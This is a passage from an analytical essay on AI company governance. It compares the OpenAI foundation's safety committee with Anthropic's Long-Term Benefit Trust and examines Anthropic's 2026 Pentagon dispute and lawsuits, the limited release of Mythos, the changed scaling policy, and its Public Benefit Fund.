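The foundation has much stronger legal powers, but the Trust is more independent of the company it oversees. Suppose each company's management wants to release a profitable model that the people responsible for safety consider too dangerous. At OpenAI, the committee could halt the release without considering the lost profit. But the committee answers to the foundation's directors, most of whom help to run the business, and the foundation would bear about a quarter of the loss. At Anthropic, all four trust-appointed directors would probably have to vote together and weigh the cost to stockholders. The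 trustees who appoint them have no shares and no seats on the board, so they would find it easier to support an expensive decision.

The difference in public enforcement matters most if the foundation's directors or the Trust's trustees do nothing. An attorney general could ask a court to make the foundation's directors take their mission seriously. The Trust is not a charity, and if its trustees lost interest, Anthropic and its larger, long-standing stockholders would be the ones entitled to enforce the Trust's terms, and they might be content with inactive trustees.

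## Anthropic's costly decisions in 2026: the Pentagon dispute and the limited release of Mythos

In early 2026 Anthropic made two decisions that risked revenue for the sake of its mission, and it also dropped a safety promise that might eventually have cost it far more. All three decisions came before April 14, when the Trust's appointees first gained a majority of the board, and no investor is known to have tried to stop any of them. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee has testified that the committee delayed two models, but nobody has given similar testimony about Anthropic's Trust. So there is still no known case of a trust-appointed majority giving up money against investors' wishes.

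### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human in control. The prohibition existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

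The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what happened next. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, Dario Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law, and that Claude was too unreliable to be trusted with killing. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

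On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because its products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. On February 26, Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

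The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's ban could have included the cloud companies that supply Anthropic's computing power. The formal designation followed in early March.

### What the refusal put at risk

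The $200 million contract was small, worth little more than a day's revenue at Anthropic's sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, though the company was smaller in February. The designation was a much bigger threat. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of one of the two lawsuits that followed, Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

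Judges described the danger to Anthropic very differently. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the designation, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, concluded that the government's actions threatened to cripple Anthropic. But Lin was also considering Trump's order and the ban on contractors, which reached much further than the designation before the appeals court.

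Despite the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of the sales Anthropic lost.

### The two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two separate procurement laws. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it, given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and misused the law. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking a contract with Anthropic immediately after calling the company a danger to national security.

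The appeals court, however, upheld the designation under the other law on September 25, by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

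Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appeared not to have decided by early December. Lin's ruling remains in effect, but so does the designation that the appeals court upheld.

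If the appeals ruling stands, any AI company that restricts military use of its models will have to treat exclusion from defence work as a foreseeable consequence. A PBC board could accept that risk under the safe harbor, but it would need to inform itself first.

### Who refused?

Lin's account of the negotiations mentions Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, but not the trustees or a board vote. The trustees may still have been involved, since Lin was deciding whether the government had broken the law and had no reason to ask who at Anthropic had approved the refusal. But the visible decision-maker was Amodei, the chief executive, and the Trust's appointees did not have a board majority at the time.

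The four directors chosen by the Trust did inherit the dispute. From April 14 until Jay Kreps left in May, they could have pressed management to drop the two restrictions and settle, but Anthropic continued both lawsuits. That was a decision of sorts, though a much easier one than the original refusal, because the company had already suffered much of the damage and might recover its position by winning.

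A post on DEV Community, a website for programmers, argues that Anthropic's governance "addressed the wrong threat", because its designers had prepared for pressure from shareholders and the pressure came from the government. The criticism is partly fair. Trustees can protect directors from investors, but they cannot make the Pentagon buy Claude or stop it from using the Defense Production Act. Still, government pressure usually affects a board because the company stands to lose money, and directors whom investors could dismiss might have found it harder to support Amodei.

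### The limited release of Mythos

On April 7, a week before the Trust's appointees gained their majority, Anthropic announced that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. Mythos was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered it only to around 40 invited organizations for defensive cybersecurity work, so that they could repair important software before attackers had equally powerful tools. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco.

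The limited release of Mythos resembles the withheld model in the earlier sections, but Anthropic gave up less. It restricted who could use Mythos but did not shelve it, and Amazon, one of its largest investors, was among those given early access. Anthropic was also short of computing power, so it could run its other models on the chips that would have served Mythos customers. The cost was the extra profit a general release would have earned over those other uses, minus the cost of any attacks customers would have carried out with the model. Anthropic has not published this figure.

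Limiting the release of Mythos could also have been good for stockholders, since a serious attack carried out with Mythos could have hurt Anthropic just as it was preparing to sell shares. Even an ordinary corporation may give up revenue to avoid that kind of harm.

According to an account attributed to the Financial Times, the trustees encouraged the limited release of Mythos. This is the most direct evidence that they have influenced a commercial decision, but it is weak, because management may already have favoured the plan. To tell whether the trustees changed anything, we would need to know what Amodei intended before he spoke to them and whether anyone at the company was arguing for a wider release.

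### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a promise to pause if those safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic adopted a new version in which it no longer promised to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular reports on the risks of its models.

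The company argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Critics replied that Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and that the promise was valuable because it would bind the company even when it became hard to keep. A pause by one company might well achieve little, but outsiders can rely less on Anthropic's remaining promises now that it has withdrawn the most demanding one.

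The change was probably good for stockholders, since a long pause would have cost far more than a $200 million contract. It also fits Anthropic's later prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as saying that the company will not unilaterally slow the development of the most advanced AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI. He thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

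The earlier policy required the board to consult the Trust before approving changes, so the trustees presumably knew about this one. Their advice is not public. They may have agreed with the company's argument, or objected and lost. The DEV Community post says the trustees can now request outside review of the risk reports, approve the choice of reviewers and receive regular safety briefings. Those powers would make the trustees less dependent on the company for information, but they do not replace a commitment to stop.

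### How investors reacted

Investors kept buying Anthropic's shares. A funding round in late May, three months after the Pentagon dispute became public and seven weeks after the Mythos announcement, valued the company at $965 billion, according to WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. By October the expected valuation was $1.5 trillion.

These figures show that the two decisions did not frighten investors away, but not that investors approved of them. Sales were growing so fast that investors could dislike both decisions and still want the shares. A company's value can also rise enormously and still be lower than it would have been under different directors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock.

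Two investors, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, though both invest with social aims and are not typical of Wall Street. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a supporting brief in their personal capacities. Since AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, that sympathy may have benefited Anthropic's stockholders.

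Anthropic later announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (October 18, 2026) that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, which might make large donations or give money directly to people whom AI has harmed economically. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares are worth $75 billion, 375 times the most the Pentagon contract could have paid.

The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and the other stockholders begin with 95 percent, worth $950 billion. If the company grows to $1.5 trillion and the board adds the extra 2 percent, they have 93 percent, worth $1.395 trillion. That is $30 billion less than they would have had without the addition, but $445 billion more than they began with.

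Even so, Anthropic made the commitment subject to stockholders' approval, so the fund is not an example of directors overriding investors. The fund is also a wholly owned subsidiary, so the shares remain under the company's control until it gives them away. The additional 2 percent will be a better test because it is at the board's discretion. The Trust's appointees could vote to give away tens of billions of dollars that other directors would prefer to keep.

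### Conviction, reputation or structure?

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA compares Anthropic with OpenAI in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appears on LexBlog. OpenAI had more elaborate protections for its mission but did not visibly resist the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic, which had thinner protections but a chief executive willing to risk the business, did resist. Goldblatt concludes that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" made the difference.

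The timing supports him, because Amodei refused in public before the Trust's appointees had a majority, and a month after writing at length about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. But comparing two companies in one dispute cannot separate the effect of leadership from that of their other differences, and a company may also resist in private.

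The effects of the founders' convictions and the company's structure are also hard to separate, because the founders were the source of both. Founders who worry about AI are more likely both to create a trust and to refuse a dangerous contract, so the two would go together even if the Trust did nothing. Even if no one used the structure, it may have made it easier for Amodei to act on his convictions and refuse, because he knew that outside investors did not control the board.

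A commercial interest in looking responsible explains the limited release of Mythos better than it explains the Pentagon dispute. Announcing that a model is too powerful for general sale is good publicity, and the company could still sell it to selected customers. Refusing Hegseth also won admirers, but Amodei knew about the threatened designation when he refused, and billions of dollars in sales is a lot to risk for publicity. He may have thought Hegseth was bluffing, since the threats to ban Claude as dangerous and to seize it as essential, made in the same meeting, contradicted each other. Even then, a chief executive who cared only about profit would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, because that carried less risk.

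Anthropic's leaders kept two restrictions on military use, but they changed the scaling policy to drop a promise that could have made the company fall behind its rivals. They may sincerely believe that staying at the front of AI development is the best way to make AI safe. Because that belief also suits stockholders very well, the leaders' conviction is not much evidence of what they would do if safety and staying ahead clearly conflicted. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz credits the company with bold stands at substantial cost but still considers its safety culture inadequate.

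Claims about the Trust's influence are hard to check. When Anthropic (2026) announced Ben Bernanke's appointment in July, it called the Trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, but gave no example of a decision the Trust had changed. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions under undisclosed terms. The charter gives the trustees no veto, so any such power must come from an unpublished agreement or from the directors they elect.

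Dated records would largely explain why Anthropic limited the release of Mythos. If minutes showed that management had planned to sell Mythos widely and changed its mind after the trustees or their directors objected, the trust structure would deserve much of the credit. If Amodei had proposed the restriction and the board had only approved it, his convictions or his commercial judgment would be the better explanation. Stockholders have a right to inspect some company records, so a lawsuit could reveal this evidence even if Anthropic never publishes it.

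Secret sacrifices, such as quietly turning away a profitable customer, would be evidence of conviction rather than concern for reputation, because a company that gives up money mainly for its reputation has little reason to hide it. The most useful evidence that the structure matters, apart from either motive, would be a disagreement in which the founders wanted to release a model, the Trust's directors refused, and the trustees kept those directors in their seats. Costly decisions made after the founders had left would also be evidence for the structure, though it may take decades to arrive.

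Investors' views should now be easier to measure. Anthropic's shares had no public price before November 19, so nobody could observe how investors valued a decision on the day the company announced it. If the board now withholds a model, researchers can estimate from the share price what investors think the decision cost them, as Klick and Sitkoff did for Hershey.
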